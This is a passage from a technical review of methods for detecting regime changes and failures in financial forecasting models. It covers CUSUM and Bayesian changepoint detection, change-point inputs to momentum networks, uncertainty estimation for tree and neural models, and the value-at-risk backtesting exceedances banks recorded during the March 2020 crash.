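These delays assume independent, normally distributed returns and known distributions before and after the change. Real returns have fatter tails. A single 4.5% move is enough to trigger the crash monitor, whose threshold is 7.8. Under a normal distribution with 1% volatility, such a move would occur about once in 600 years, but real markets produce them far more often, including during episodes that end within a day or two. Volatility also clusters, so one unusual day makes another more likely, and the second adds less new evidence than the formula assumes. Fat tails and clustering both make false alarms more frequent than the developer planned.

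The size of the change is also unknown in advance. The crash monitor's running total drifts upwards only if true volatility exceeds about 1.7%. After a rise to 1.5%, it drifts downwards on average, so the monitor could take a very long time to detect a change that a better-tuned CUSUM would catch in about 23 days. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko cite experiments in which a wrong guess about the new distribution severely lengthened the detection delay. Running several CUSUMs with different tunings reduces this risk, but each one adds false alarms.

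The choice of method seems to matter less. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko prefer the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the evidence for every possible date of the change, whereas the CUSUM uses only the most likely date. Shiryaev–Roberts has the shortest average delay when the change comes after a long series of false alarms, as is realistic in market monitoring. In their case study on financial data, both methods performed well and Shiryaev–Roberts seemed slightly better. One case study can't establish much of an advantage, and neither method can detect a change quickly when D is very small.

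### Bayesian change-point detection

In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) proposed tracking the probability of each possible run length, which is the number of days since the last change. Every day the run either grows by one day or drops to zero. The developer specifies how likely a change is on any given day and what range of conditions could follow it, rather than a single fixed guess about the new regime. Each new return raises the probability of the run lengths that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others.

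Suppose the market regime has a 1-in-250 chance of changing on any day, and the new volatility is equally likely to be 1%, 2% or 4%. After years at 1% volatility, the market falls 3% on three days in a row. A 3% fall is about 11 times as likely in a new regime as in the old one, but new regimes are rare, so the probability of a recent change rises to only 4% after the first day. It reaches 42% after the second and 92% after the third.

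This method avoids one weakness of the hidden Markov model, which assigns every new regime to the closest of its existing states. It gives each regime new parameters, so the regime's volatility need not match that of any earlier period. The parameters still have to fall within the range the developer allowed. If the true volatility in the example were 8%, the monitor would detect a change very quickly but would underestimate the risk afterwards.

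*Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) describes how a forecast can average the predictions for all possible run lengths, weighting each prediction by the probability of its run length. After a likely change, the forecast therefore gives little weight to data from before the change. The few days since then contain little information, so at first the forecast mainly reflects the developer's assumptions about new regimes.

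The basic method also assumes that observations within a regime are independent, as *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) points out. Clusters of volatile days violate this assumption, so the method can mistake an ordinary cluster for a new regime. Choosing the probability at which to act also involves the same trade-off as choosing a CUSUM threshold. In the example, acting at 40% instead of waiting for 90% saves a day but leads to more false alarms.

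### Change-point scores in momentum models

Momentum strategies buy assets that have been rising and sell short those that have been falling, so they tend to lose money when a trend reverses. Wood, Roberts and Zohren (2021), in *Slow Momentum with Fast Reversion*, tried to reduce these losses by giving a trading model information about recent change points. Their model is an LSTM, a neural network that reads a series in order and keeps a running memory of it. It directly outputs a position between −1 (fully short) and +1 (fully long) for each asset, and is trained to maximise the Sharpe ratio.

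The change-point module looks at a window of recent returns, for example the last 21 days, and fits two statistical models to them. Both are Gaussian processes, flexible curves defined by how strongly values on different days relate to each other. The first uses one such relationship for the whole window. The second allows the relationship to change at some date within the window, for example because volatility has risen or moves have started to reverse more quickly. If Δ is the improvement in log-likelihood from allowing a change, then

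score = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

The LSTM receives this score and the estimated location of the change within the window, along with past returns and standard trend indicators. It needs no fixed alarm threshold because it learns from past data how to adjust its trading positions to different scores.

The score lies between 0 and 1, but it is not the probability of a change. It is 0.5 if allowing a change does not improve the fit, and an improvement of only 3 raises it to 0.95. The model that allows a change has more adjustable parameters, so it will usually fit at least slightly better even when nothing has happened. In two of their charts, Wood and colleagues marked a new regime only when the score exceeded 0.995 or 0.9995.

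For S&P 500 futures in the first quarter of 2020, Δ was about 40, the score was practically 1, and the estimated date matched the start of the crash. However, this example used returns from the whole quarter, so it shows that the module can locate a crash afterwards, but not how early the score would have risen in February.

Wood and colleagues evaluated the model on 50 futures contracts covering commodities, shares, bonds and currencies. They trained it on past data and tested it on the following five years. From 1995 to 2020, the average Sharpe ratio was 1.62 without the change-point inputs and 2.16 with them, an improvement of a third. From 2015 to 2020, the improvement was about 70%.

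The Sharpe ratio depended heavily on the length of the window. It was 1.77 with a 10-day window, 2.08 with a 63-day window, and only 1.45 with a 252-day window, lower than with no change-point inputs. A very short window contains too little evidence, while a year-long one can still reflect a change from many months ago. The ratio of 2.16 comes from rechoosing the window length for each test period, using only earlier data.

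These results exclude trading costs. The model changes its positions often, and its advantage over traditional momentum strategies disappeared once average costs exceeded about 2 basis points (0.02%) per trade. That is a small margin for a strategy that covers markets such as lumber and orange juice.

### The Momentum Transformer in 2020

A follow-up paper, *Trading with the Momentum Transformer* (Wood, Giegerich and colleagues, 2021), gives separate results for the pandemic. The Momentum Transformer combines an LSTM with attention, which lets the network draw directly on any earlier day in its input. An LSTM alone has to carry old information forward step by step and tends to lose it after a sharp change. The table shows Sharpe ratios before costs, averaged over five training runs.

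| Model | 2015–2020 | 1 January to 15 October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding every asset | 0.37 | −0.19 |
| LSTM | 0.82 | −1.50 |
| Standard Transformer, without an LSTM | 1.53 | 3.38 |
| Momentum Transformer | 1.71 | 1.22 |
| Momentum Transformer with change-point inputs | 2.00 | 2.47 |

The change-point inputs doubled the Momentum Transformer's Sharpe ratio in 2020, but the standard Transformer did even better without them. Change-point detection therefore helped with the crash and rebound, but was apparently not the best way to handle them. According to the paper, the standard Transformer did especially well once the new upward trend was established, so its result is weak evidence of how quickly it recognised the crash.

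The 2020 period also lasts only nine and a half months. An annualised Sharpe ratio measured over that time has a standard error of more than 1, so the gap between 1.22 and 2.47 could be largely luck. Averaging over five training runs doesn't solve this, since all five traded through the same months.

The LSTM had performed reasonably well during the 2008 financial crisis. The authors suggest that prices showed more warning signs before that crisis, whereas the 2020 crash was sudden and had an outside cause. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

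Trading costs again remove most of the benefit. From 2015 to 2020, the change-point inputs raised the Momentum Transformer's Sharpe ratio by 0.29 before costs, by 0.12 with costs of 2 basis points, and by 0.02 with costs of 3 basis points. At 3 basis points, the model lost money with or without the change-point inputs. The networks were trained without accounting for costs, so training that included them might lead to less trading and keep more of the gain.

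Sanderink lists newer Bayesian methods for finding change points in markets, including two from 2025. Like the momentum models, they look for changes in market data rather than in a ranker's own results.

### Waiting for the model's own results

The most direct way to monitor a ranker is to check whether its recent rankings were right. Sanderink's main health score relies mostly on the RankIC of matured outcomes, which are known only after 20 days. Rankings made shortly before a break provide a partial warning, because part of their 20-day period falls after the break (half of it, for a ranking made ten days before).

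The health score adds a further delay because it uses a moving average in which the weight of a result halves every 30 trading days. If a ranker had stopped working at the close on 19 February 2020, rankings made under the new conditions would have started to enter the average on 18 March. They would have made up half of it only around the end of April, after the market had recovered much of its loss.

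A shorter average would react faster but be noisier. Sanderink calculates that detecting a drop of 0.028 in average RankIC takes 722 trading days, or nearly three years, compared with a target of 30 days. With 86 shares, chance alone gives a single day's RankIC a standard deviation of about 0.108. For a drop of 0.028 to be twice the standard error of the average, a monitor needs (2 × 0.108 / 0.028)², or about 60, independent days. But the 20-day results of consecutive rankings share 19 days of returns and are highly correlated, which multiplies the number of days needed by 12.

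A larger drop is much easier to detect. The average 20-day RankIC was 0.062 lower after 2023 than it had been until then. By the same calculation, detecting a drop of that size would take about 145 trading days, or seven months. Ranking more shares would also help by reducing the noise in each day's RankIC, but Sanderink estimates that even with 800 shares, detecting the smaller drop would still take 78 days.

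### Scoring the first five days

Sanderink shortens the 20-day wait by scoring each ranking on the returns of its first five days. This partial result arrives 15 trading days before the full one. Consecutive five-day results also share only four days of returns, compared with 19 for consecutive 20-day results, so a month of them contains more separate evidence.

A CUSUM then adds up the shortfalls. Each day it adds the normal level of the partial RankIC minus the current level, less a small allowance for noise. The current level is a moving average with a half-life of ten days. Suppose, for illustration, that the normal level is 0.07, the current level stays at −0.03 and the allowance is 0.05. The total then rises by 0.05 a day, and a threshold of 0.5 triggers an alarm after ten days. When the ranker works normally, the allowance pulls the total back towards zero.

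To test this monitor, Sanderink dated each break to the day when a five-day average of RankIC fell below its 30th percentile for the period up to 2023 and stayed there for at least three days. For 23 of the 39 breaks, the inputs had shown no unusual drift in the preceding 20 days, so an input monitor had little chance of giving a warning.

The partial-result CUSUM distinguished periods of failure from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.714 for the slower monitor based on full 20-day results. It detected 10 of the 21 hidden breaks up to 2023, while the slower monitor detected 5. When both detected a break, the CUSUM was earlier by a median of 25 trading days. Using partial results accounts for only 15 of those days, and the rest probably comes from the shorter moving average and the CUSUM itself.

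The 25-day lead is based on five breaks at most, and the CUSUM still missed 11 of the 21. Its false-alarm rate was about 10%. If this is a share of trading days, as the day-by-day scoring suggests, that is roughly 25 days a year, far more than one false alarm per decade. The two monitors performed equally well on breaks that followed a visible drift in the inputs. The advantage still held in the data from 2024 on, which Sanderink had not used for tuning, with AUROCs of 0.775 and 0.685.

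A five-day result can also be misleading, because the ranker forecasts returns over 20 days and a ranking that looks wrong after a week may still turn out right. Shortening the window further would give a result another day or two sooner, but it would be more misleading.

Sanderink also tried to shorten the wait by combining the slower monitor with a measure of input drift, which is available the same day. At an equal false-alarm rate, the combination saved a median of zero days. Accepting an alarm from either measure increased the false-alarm rate from 11.2% to 18.0%.

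### Yesterday's failures and today's

The main health score detects past failures much better than current ones. Its AUROC of 0.72 measures how well it identifies whether the latest matured RankIC is positive, and that RankIC evaluates a ranking made 20 trading days earlier. Matured RankICs change slowly, with a correlation of about 0.87 from one day to the next, so an average of recent values resembles the latest one. Sanderink acknowledges that the AUROC mainly measures this persistence.

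An investor deciding whether to follow today's ranking needs to know whether it will fail, and the health score predicts this barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.523. The investor can still use the score to identify a bad period that lasts for months, but only after many rankings in that period have failed, and can't use it to tell which days within the period will be bad.

Sanderink's system took 18 days to issue a low-confidence alert after the tariff announcement of 2 April 2026. It issues this alert when a rescaled version of the health score stays below 0.30 for two weekly readings. On 6 April the reading was still 0.330, although the RankIC for that week turned out to be −0.604, a strongly reversed ranking. The reading fell to 0.247 on 13 April as the bad result entered the average, and a reading of 0.249 on 20 April triggered the alert.

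## Whether a model's own uncertainty rises in a crisis

A trading model can estimate its own uncertainty when it makes each forecast. If that estimate rose whenever the market became unfamiliar, an investor could spot the change without waiting weeks for a RankIC. Whether it rises depends on the type of model and how the developer calculates the estimate. Boosted decision trees, a leading choice for ranking stocks, are among the worst at signalling unfamiliar markets this way.

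### Noise and missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome that more data would not remove. Suppose a model has learned from 10,000 earnings announcements that a share typically moves 6% the next day, up about as often as down. Another 10,000 examples would make the 6% estimate more precise, but the direction would be just as hard to predict. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, which more data or a better model could reduce. In March 2020, a model trained on the years since 2010 had no examples of airlines grounding most of their planes. A few such episodes in its data could have improved its forecasts.

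Sanderink argues that a trading system should take smaller positions when noise rises but should not trade at all when it lacks the knowledge to make a forecast. If a forecast of +1% is right on average and the noise doubles, halving the position keeps the risk the same as before and still leaves a positive expected return. If the model has no basis for the forecast, the true expected return could just as well be −1%, and the halved position could still be expected to lose money.

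To separate the two, a developer can compare several versions of a model:

total variance = average noise variance + variance of the forecasts

Suppose five versions of a model forecast a share's 20-day return as 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.0%, 1.0% and 1.1% on a quiet day, and as −4%, 0%, 1%, 3% and 5% in a crisis. The average forecast is 1% in both cases, but the standard deviation of the forecasts rises from 0.06% to 3.0%. If the noise in returns also rises from 8% to 20%, total uncertainty goes from 8.0% to 20.2%, and nearly all of it is noise. A monitor that tracks only the total therefore works much like a volatility index and misses the nearly fiftyfold rise in disagreement between the versions.

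Sanderink cites a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues, which found that in practice, methods rarely separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly, especially after a covariate shift.

### How neural networks produce an estimate

A deep ensemble consists of several neural networks, often five, trained on the same data from different random starting points. The variance of their forecasts is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The method assumes that networks that fit the training data equally well will differ where the data don't constrain their forecasts. It also takes a lot of computation. Sanderink calculates that training five networks for each of the 109 test rounds would require 545 full training runs.

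Monte Carlo dropout creates many versions of one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's neurons at each training step. The developer leaves it on during forecasting, repeats each forecast 50 times, and uses the variance of the results as the uncertainty estimate. Gal and Ghahramani proposed the method in 2016 as an approximation to Bayesian inference, but Sanderink notes that later researchers dispute this interpretation.

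In a simple linear model, the variance has an exact formula. If dropout removes each input with probability p and scales up the others to compensate, then

variance = p / (1 − p) × (c₁² + c₂² + …)

where each c is one input's contribution to the forecast. Four inputs that contribute 0.5% each give a forecast of 2%. The standard deviation is 0.33% if p is 10% and 0.65% if p is 30%, so the developer's choice of dropout rate alone can double it. If all four inputs triple in a crisis, the standard deviation triples too. With the same weights, it would do so even if the training data contained hundreds of similar days, because the amount of data does not appear in the formula. Larger networks are more complicated, but a rise in dropout variance can likewise reflect larger inputs as well as unfamiliar ones.

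A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each of its weights instead of a single value. The developer chooses a starting distribution, the training data narrow it, and the forecast averages over all the weights that remain plausible. Large networks make the exact calculation impossible, so developers approximate it. For a straight line through the origin, it is easy:

uncertainty of the forecast = σ × |x| / √(sum of squared training inputs)

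With noise σ of 8% and 1,000 training days on which the input x had a typical size of 1, the uncertainty is 0.25% for an input of 1 and 2.5% for an input of 10, so it grows with distance from the training data, as it should. But the formula assumes that the same line holds at all times. If the true slope changes from +1 to −1, the forecast for an input of 1 is off by two percentage points, while the calculated uncertainty stays at 0.25%. The other methods have the same weakness, because a concept shift leaves their estimates unchanged if the inputs look familiar.

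Evidential regression trains a single network to output four numbers that describe a range of possible averages and noise levels. One of them, ν, acts like a count of similar past observations, and the epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by ν. If the noise has a standard deviation of 8% and ν is 100, the epistemic standard deviation is 0.8%. If the noise rises to 20% and ν stays the same, it becomes 2%, even though the input is no less familiar. The method works only if ν falls on unfamiliar inputs, but the training data contain no such inputs from which the network could learn this. Sanderink cites a 2025 study by Wong and colleagues in which the method's estimates were systematically wrong when volatility came in clusters.

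### Why tree models can agree on an unprecedented day

These methods, which researchers developed for neural networks, do not transfer easily to decision trees. A tree sorts shares by yes-or-no questions, such as whether daily volatility is above 3%. All shares above the highest threshold end up in the same leaf, so if the highest volatility in the training data was 4%, the tree makes the same forecast at 9% as at 4%.

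A developer can still train several tree models on different samples of the data and measure how much they disagree. Suppose there are five models whose highest volatility thresholds are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.1%, 3.3% and 3.5%. Below its threshold, each model forecasts a return of +0.5%. Above their thresholds, the models forecast −1.0%, −1.2%, −0.9%, −1.1% and −0.8% respectively.

A volatility of 3.05% is well within the training data. It is above the thresholds of two models and below those of the other three, so the standard deviation of the forecasts is 0.79%. At 9%, which is outside the training data, all five models use their outermost leaves and the standard deviation is only 0.14%. The measured uncertainty is therefore more than five times as high on the familiar day as on the unprecedented one. Adding more models does not solve this, because each of them also has an outermost leaf.

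Sanderink lists uncertainty methods designed for trees, including one that uses the variance within each leaf and another that measures disagreement between randomised models. The outermost leaf limits both, since its stored variance is also the same for inputs of 4% and 9%. Rankers that replace their inputs with ranks have a further problem, because a rank never leaves its usual range.

Sanderink directly tested disagreement as a warning sign, using a component of the health score that measures how differently two independently trained rankers order the same shares. This measure was no better than guessing at predicting whether the main ranker's recent record would be poor 5, 10 or 15 trading days later, with AUROCs of 0.512, 0.497 and 0.490. The test does not isolate the effect of the outermost leaves, because two rankers trained on the same history can also fail together after a concept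 shift.

### When neural networks do better

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Far outside the training data, such a network's forecast follows a straight line whose slope depends partly on the network's random initial weights. If the slopes of two networks differ by 0.5, their forecasts move another 0.5 apart with every further unit of distance, so their disagreement keeps growing as the market becomes more extreme. Networks whose units level off at high values, such as LSTMs, behave more like decision trees, and their disagreement can stop growing.

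Li and colleagues found some evidence that a network's uncertainty rises in crises. They calculated dropout variance for five US share indices over several decades, and it was generally higher and more spread out in recessions than at other times. Reconstruction error followed the same pattern. However, the comparison covers whole recessions, so it does not show when the variance rose. Prices also swing more in recessions, which can raise dropout variance by itself.

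Comparing different kinds of models may be more informative than comparing copies of one. *Trading with the Devil* (Zhang, 2025) cites earlier research in which different risk models disagreed more during market distress. A direct comparison between neural ensembles and trees would need to test both on the same shares and dates. Sanderink did not run one, reasoning that a weak neural ranker would have made it hard to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimate from the quality of the ranking.

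### Predicting the errors directly

Lahlou and colleagues proposed direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP), in which the developer trains a second model on the first model's past errors to predict how large the next one will be. The developer then subtracts an estimate of the error that noise alone would cause. In theory, the remainder is the error that a better model could have avoided. This includes error caused by the model having the wrong form, which a Bayesian calculation within that form would miss. DEUP requires neither an ensemble nor a neural network.

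Sanderink adapted the method to stock ranking by measuring the error in ranks. If the ranker places a share at the 90th percentile and its return turns out to be at the 40th, the error is 0.50. The second model, also made of boosted trees, predicts this error from 14 inputs, including the share's score and rank, its volatility and recent return, and the state of the market. In each test round it trains only on errors from earlier rounds. The uncertainty score is

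ê = max(0, g − a)

where g is the predicted error and a is the noise floor. If g is 0.38 and a is 0.30, the score is 0.08.

The noise floor is a percentile of recent errors, the same for every share on a given date. Subtracting it therefore does not change the order of the shares and cannot distinguish a share with a noisy return from one that the ranker misjudges. When used to compare shares, the score in effect predicts the total error.

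It does have some skill at this. The table shows its rank correlation with the errors that followed.

| Forecast horizon | Development, to 2023 | Holdout, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 0.142 | 0.192 |
| 60 days | 0.103 | 0.140 |
| 90 days | 0.138 | 0.248 |

The correlation was higher in the holdout at every horizon, which is evidence against overfitting. When Sanderink sorted shares into five groups by score, the average error rose from each group to the next. Even so, a correlation of 0.19 is weak. The score's AUROC for detecting shares with especially large errors was between 0.53 and 0.61, depending on the horizon.

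Part of any such correlation comes from how ranks work. If a ranker had no skill at all, a share placed in the middle would be off by 0.25 on average and a share placed at the very top by 0.50, because its true rank could be further away. The score is therefore highest for the shares the ranker rates as the best or worst, which complicates its use in setting position sizes. But this effect explains little of the score's skill. After Sanderink removed the influence of rank from both the predictions and the errors, the correlation fell only from 0.186 to 0.178.

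### From single shares to the whole strategy

If the score identifies the shares the ranker is likely to misplace, its average over all shares might identify the days on which the whole ranking will fail. Sanderink tested this on 1,865 trading days between December 2016 and May 2024, counting a day as bad if its ranking's RankIC was negative. The daily average of the predicted errors had an AUROC of about 0.55, which Sanderink considers indistinguishable from chance. The median, the 90th percentile and the spread of the scores did no better. Sanderink also adapted several methods that estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.435 to 0.527.

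The test covers only the first 84 trading days of the holdout, from January to May 2024. The daily average reached an AUROC of 0.750 on those days, but Sanderink discounts this figure because the period is short and the inputs were shifting at the same time, so the average could have responded to that shift. The 84 days also contain only about four separate 20-day periods. Over the same days, the average did worse than chance (0.427) at identifying whether the latest matured RankIC was positive.

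The poor result over the long sample is partly a matter of what the second model learns. It estimates the average error for a given set of inputs over all past regimes. If the same inputs suddenly lead to larger errors, its prediction stays the same until it retrains. Sanderink expresses the limit as

best possible accuracy = (1 + δ) / 2

where accuracy is averaged over the old and new regimes, and δ measures how far the distribution of inputs has moved, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. With a δ of 0.2, no detector that uses only these scores can exceed 60%.

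Averaging also removes less noise than one might expect, because the scores of different shares rise and fall together. For N shares whose scores have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average, as a fraction of the variance of one score, is

1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ

With 84 shares and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the average is still 55% as noisy as a single score, compared with 11% if the scores were independent. Adding more shares would lower the 55% figure by less than one percentage point.

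An experiment with photographs supports this explanation. Sanderink applied the same averaging rule to an image classifier tested on 95 sets of 10,000 distorted pictures. The average predicted error separated the sets on which the classifier failed from the rest with an AUROC of 0.955. When Sanderink left the pictures unchanged and changed their correct labels, the AUROC was exactly 0.500, no better than chance. Averaging can therefore work well when there are many nearly independent items and the inputs change visibly. A list of about 84 shares has far fewer items, and they are related.

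A crash like the one in 2020 changes the inputs, so the pooled score might have risen. Sanderink gives no separate result for it, and the first of the study's crisis windows starts in June 2020. The second model's predicted error also has an upper limit because the model consists of trees. Once market volatility passes the model's highest threshold for that input, a further rise doesn't change the prediction.

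### A trading agent with three uncertainty signals

Li and colleagues instead let a trading agent learn what to do with uncertainty estimates. The agent uses reinforcement learning, trying actions on past data and adjusting its behaviour according to the rewards. Its inputs are prices, trading volume, technical indicators and up to three uncertainty signals.

Two of the signals are reconstruction error, which measures how unfamiliar the inputs are, and dropout variance, which measures epistemic uncertainty. To measure aleatoric uncertainty, an LSTM forecasts the next three closing prices, and four indicators each classify the forecast path as rising or falling. The resulting signal is +1 if at least three indicate a rise, −1 if at least three indicate a fall, and 0 otherwise.

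That is a questionable measure of noise. All four indicators use the same current price and the same three forecasts, so they can disagree only if the forecast path changes direction. The signal also includes information about whether prices are likely to rise or fall, although the design was supposed to keep price forecasts out of the agent's inputs. Some of the benefit may come from this forecast rather than from the uncertainty measure.

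The tests covered the recessions of 1990–91, 2001, 2007–09 and 2020 on the S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Jones, Russell 2000 and Wilshire 5000 indices. Three indices lacked data for the earliest recession, which left 17 tests. The agent with all three signals had an average return of 21.67% and a Sharpe ratio of 1.50, compared with 3.23% and 0.23 for the standard agent. According to the paper's list of methods, the three-signal agent used plain reconstruction error, while other agents used a version weighted by each input's influence on the price forecast.

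These averages do not quite match the individual results, which average about 22% for the three-signal agent and 4.4% for the standard one. For the 2007–09 recession, the text gives 30.93% and 4.28%, while the individual results average 32.9% and 8.1%. The three-signal agent is well ahead either way, but the discrepancies make the exact figures less certain.

Agents with only one signal also did much better than the standard agent. Based on the individual results, those using the indicator signal, which includes a price forecast, did best. They averaged about 17%, compared with 15% for dropout variance and 14% for reconstruction error. The similar gains from three very different signals could also mean that the standard agent was a weak benchmark. On the Nasdaq in 2007–09, it returned −0.34% with a worst drawdown of only 0.60%, so it must have stayed almost entirely out of the market.

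The table shows returns in the 2020 test, in percent, for four of the indices.

| Signals given to the agent | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Dow Jones | Russell 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.0 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Dropout variance | 8.5 | 12.4 | 7.8 | 0.9 |
| Indicator signal | 9.0 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1.0 |
| Error combined with input importance by weighted sum, plus dropout variance | 5.3 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 0.8 |
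| All three | 10.4 | 10.5 | 12.6 | 9.9 |

In 2020, the three-signal agent earned about half its overall average, and on the S&P 500 and Nasdaq it did slightly worse than the agent that used only reconstruction error. Li and colleagues note that some of the weighted versions lagged in rapid recoveries, especially in 2020. On the Russell 2000, the dropout agent gained 0.9% with a worst drawdown of 1.1%, which suggests it stayed mostly out of the market and missed the rebound.

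Each agent's training data included the previous recession, which for the 2020 agents was the financial crisis. The researchers tuned the agents on the period before each recession and the recession's first 30%, then tested them on the remaining 70%. The official US recession of 2020 lasted only two months, so the test covered about six weeks. If it ran from 19 March to 30 April, holding the S&P 500 would have gained about 21%, twice the three-signal agent's 10.4%. If it started a few weeks earlier, the test included much of the crash, and the agent's gain would be impressive. The standard agent's 16% drawdown suggests an earlier start, since the index's drawdown after 19 March was only 7%, but the paper does not include the return from holding the index.

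Every test also took place in a recession, whose dates were made official only afterwards. The results therefore do not show how much an uncertain agent would lose by staying out of a calm, rising market. The paper does not mention trading costs. The researchers trained each agent five times with different random seeds and averaged the actions, which reduces the influence of luck in training, but they do not report how much the five runs differed.

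### Strategies built on pretrained models

Some trading strategies now start from a pretrained model, a large neural network already trained on many kinds of time series. A firm then fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on its own market data. Zhang examined whether strategies built from the same pretrained model share the same risks. The study used five pretrained models, including TimesFM and Chronos, and second-by-second prices of US shares and cryptocurrencies from January 2023 to January 2025.

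Zhang created many strategies from each pretrained base model by varying settings such as the signal size needed to trade and the loss at which to sell. These strategies had much more similar returns and volatilities than those built on conventional networks, and the groups from different base models overlapped. After an adjustment for uncertainty, a straight line between risk and return explained 72% to 86% of the variation in returns within each pretrained group, compared with 17% to 47% for the conventional networks.

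This similarity is a problem for any ensemble built from one base model. Suppose the base model's forecast is wrong by 3% and fine-tuning moves each strategy's forecast up or down by about 0.5%. The disagreement between the strategies is then about 0.5%, because it doesn't include the 3% error they share. Investors who built separate strategies on the same base model could likewise all measure low uncertainty on a day when all their forecasts are wrong.

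To estimate how much of a strategy's risk comes from the base model, Zhang backtested several dropout versions of the strategy and measured the variance of their returns. Zhang interprets this variance as epistemic uncertainty, assuming that competition between traders quickly removes any noise they can observe. Zhang does not test this assumption, and calls the shared risk epistemic in the abstract but aleatoric in a later section. The tighter clustering does not depend on this interpretation and is the more reliable finding, although it comes from a period without a crash on the scale of 2020.

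## Prediction intervals and loss limits when markets shift

A loss limit with a stated probability is easier to check than a dropout variance or a reconstruction error, which cannot be checked directly because they don't specify how often something should happen. If losses should exceed the limit on 1% of days, an investor can count the days on which they did. International rules require banks to do this, and newer statistical methods use the count to adjust the limit automatically. Most of these methods react only after losses have exceeded the limit, which is a serious weakness in a crash that lasts 23 trading days.

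### Value-at-risk and its backtest

Value-at-risk (VaR) is a limit that a portfolio's loss should exceed only on a stated share of days, for example 1%. The simplest way to estimate it is historical simulation, which takes the limit directly from past returns. With 250 past days, the 99% VaR is roughly the third-largest loss. If that loss was 3%, the VaR of a $100 million portfolio is $3 million.

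This limit adjusts slowly at the start of a crash, because three large losses must occur before the third-largest is large. The S&P 500 fell 7.6%, 9.5% and 12% on 9, 12 and 16 March 2020. The limit reached 7.6% only after the third of these falls, so the 5.2% fall on 18 March stayed within it.

An exceedance is a day when the loss is larger than the VaR forecast. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank regulators, introduced a backtest that counts a bank's exceedances over the past 250 trading days. An accurate 99% VaR forecast produces an average of 2.5 exceedances over that period. The count puts the bank in one of three "traffic-light" zones and determines a multiplier for its capital requirement. The last column assumes that exceedances are independent.

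| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance with an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 89% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.40 to 3.85 | 11% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 0.03% |

The test rarely puts an accurate model in the red zone, but it often misses a moderately bad one. A model with exceedances on 2% of days, twice the intended share, still has a 44% chance of a green result.

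The multiplier applies to the sum of two VaR figures, one from recent data and one from a period of severe stress, which before 2020 was nearly always 2008. If they total $300 million, moving from the green zone to the red zone raises this part of the bank's capital requirement from $900 million to $1.2 billion.

### Banks' models in March 2020

The most detailed public figures come from Federal Reserve staff. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) counted 57 exceedances at nine systemically important US banks in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 per bank. Accurate models would have averaged about 0.6. Most of the exceedances were in March.

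Losses on credit, such as company bonds, contributed to 50 of the 57 exceedances, losses on interest-rate positions to 32, and losses on shares to 20. (One exceedance can have several causes.) Some of these markets moved far more than regulators had tested for. In a severe stress scenario that the Federal Reserve published in early February 2020, the extra yield on top-rated five-year municipal bonds rose by 0.28 percentage points over a quarter, but it actually rose by 2.15 points.

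Abboud and colleagues also tested how simple VaR models would have performed in the same quarter. A GARCH model forecasts tomorrow's variance from today's variance and squared return, so a large move raises the next day's forecast. The table shows exceedances in the quarter at the 99% level.

| Model | S&P 500 | US Treasuries | Equal mix of shares, Treasuries and company bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
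| Historical simulation | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| GARCH, coefficients updated daily | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| GARCH, coefficients from 2019 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| GARCH, coefficients from 2019 and data a week old | 8 | 2 | 11 |

In all four rows, the mixed portfolio had more exceedances than shares or Treasuries alone, probably because of the concept shift in mid-March, when Treasuries stopped offsetting losses on shares. A limit based on the portfolio's past returns relies on that offset.

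Even the GARCH model with daily updates had about ten times the expected number. Its estimated coefficients changed during the crash, with the weight on the latest squared return rising from 0.29 on 6 March to 0.39 three weeks later. If volatility is 1% and the market then falls 4%, the earlier coefficients give a 99% VaR of 5.3% for the next day and the later ones give 6.1%, ignoring the model's small constant. The standard errors of the two weights are 0.07 and 0.11, so part of the apparent change could be noise.

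The banks averaged 6.3 exceedances, close to the best simple model's 6, so Abboud and colleagues blame unusual markets more than deficient models. The comparison is rough because the banks held much more complicated portfolios and had an incentive to set VaR too high, which would have reduced their exceedances. The result mainly shows that a good limit was hard to calculate, but a limit that is exceeded ten times as often as it should be is still a bad guide to risk.

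The backtest uses a hypothetical result, which assumes that the bank keeps the previous day's portfolio unchanged. Hypothetical losses on exceedance days came to $6.3 billion, but trading volume rose in March and the largest banks earned more than enough on new trades to offset their losses. An investor who only holds positions does not earn this trading income.

### Higher multipliers and relief

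Without relief, the exceedances would have raised US banks' capital requirements by $3.3 billion, or 9% of their market-risk capital. Regulators feared that banks would respond by lending and trading less during a crisis. They first let banks cap the multiplier at its level of 31 December 2019, then excluded all exceedances between 6 and 27 March 2020 from the count.

European regulators had a similar problem. The European Banking Authority's *Statement on the application of the prudential framework on targeted aspects* (2020) reports that a high number of exceedances had raised the multiplier at some banks. EU law let supervisors ignore exceedances in actual results if the model was not at fault, but not those in hypothetical results. On 16 April, the ECB (2020) therefore temporarily reduced a separate part of the multiplier, which supervisors set themselves. The aim was to counteract the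 increase from the backtest, according to *ECB banking supervision provides temporary relief for capital requirements for market risk*, a summary by the law firm Ganado.

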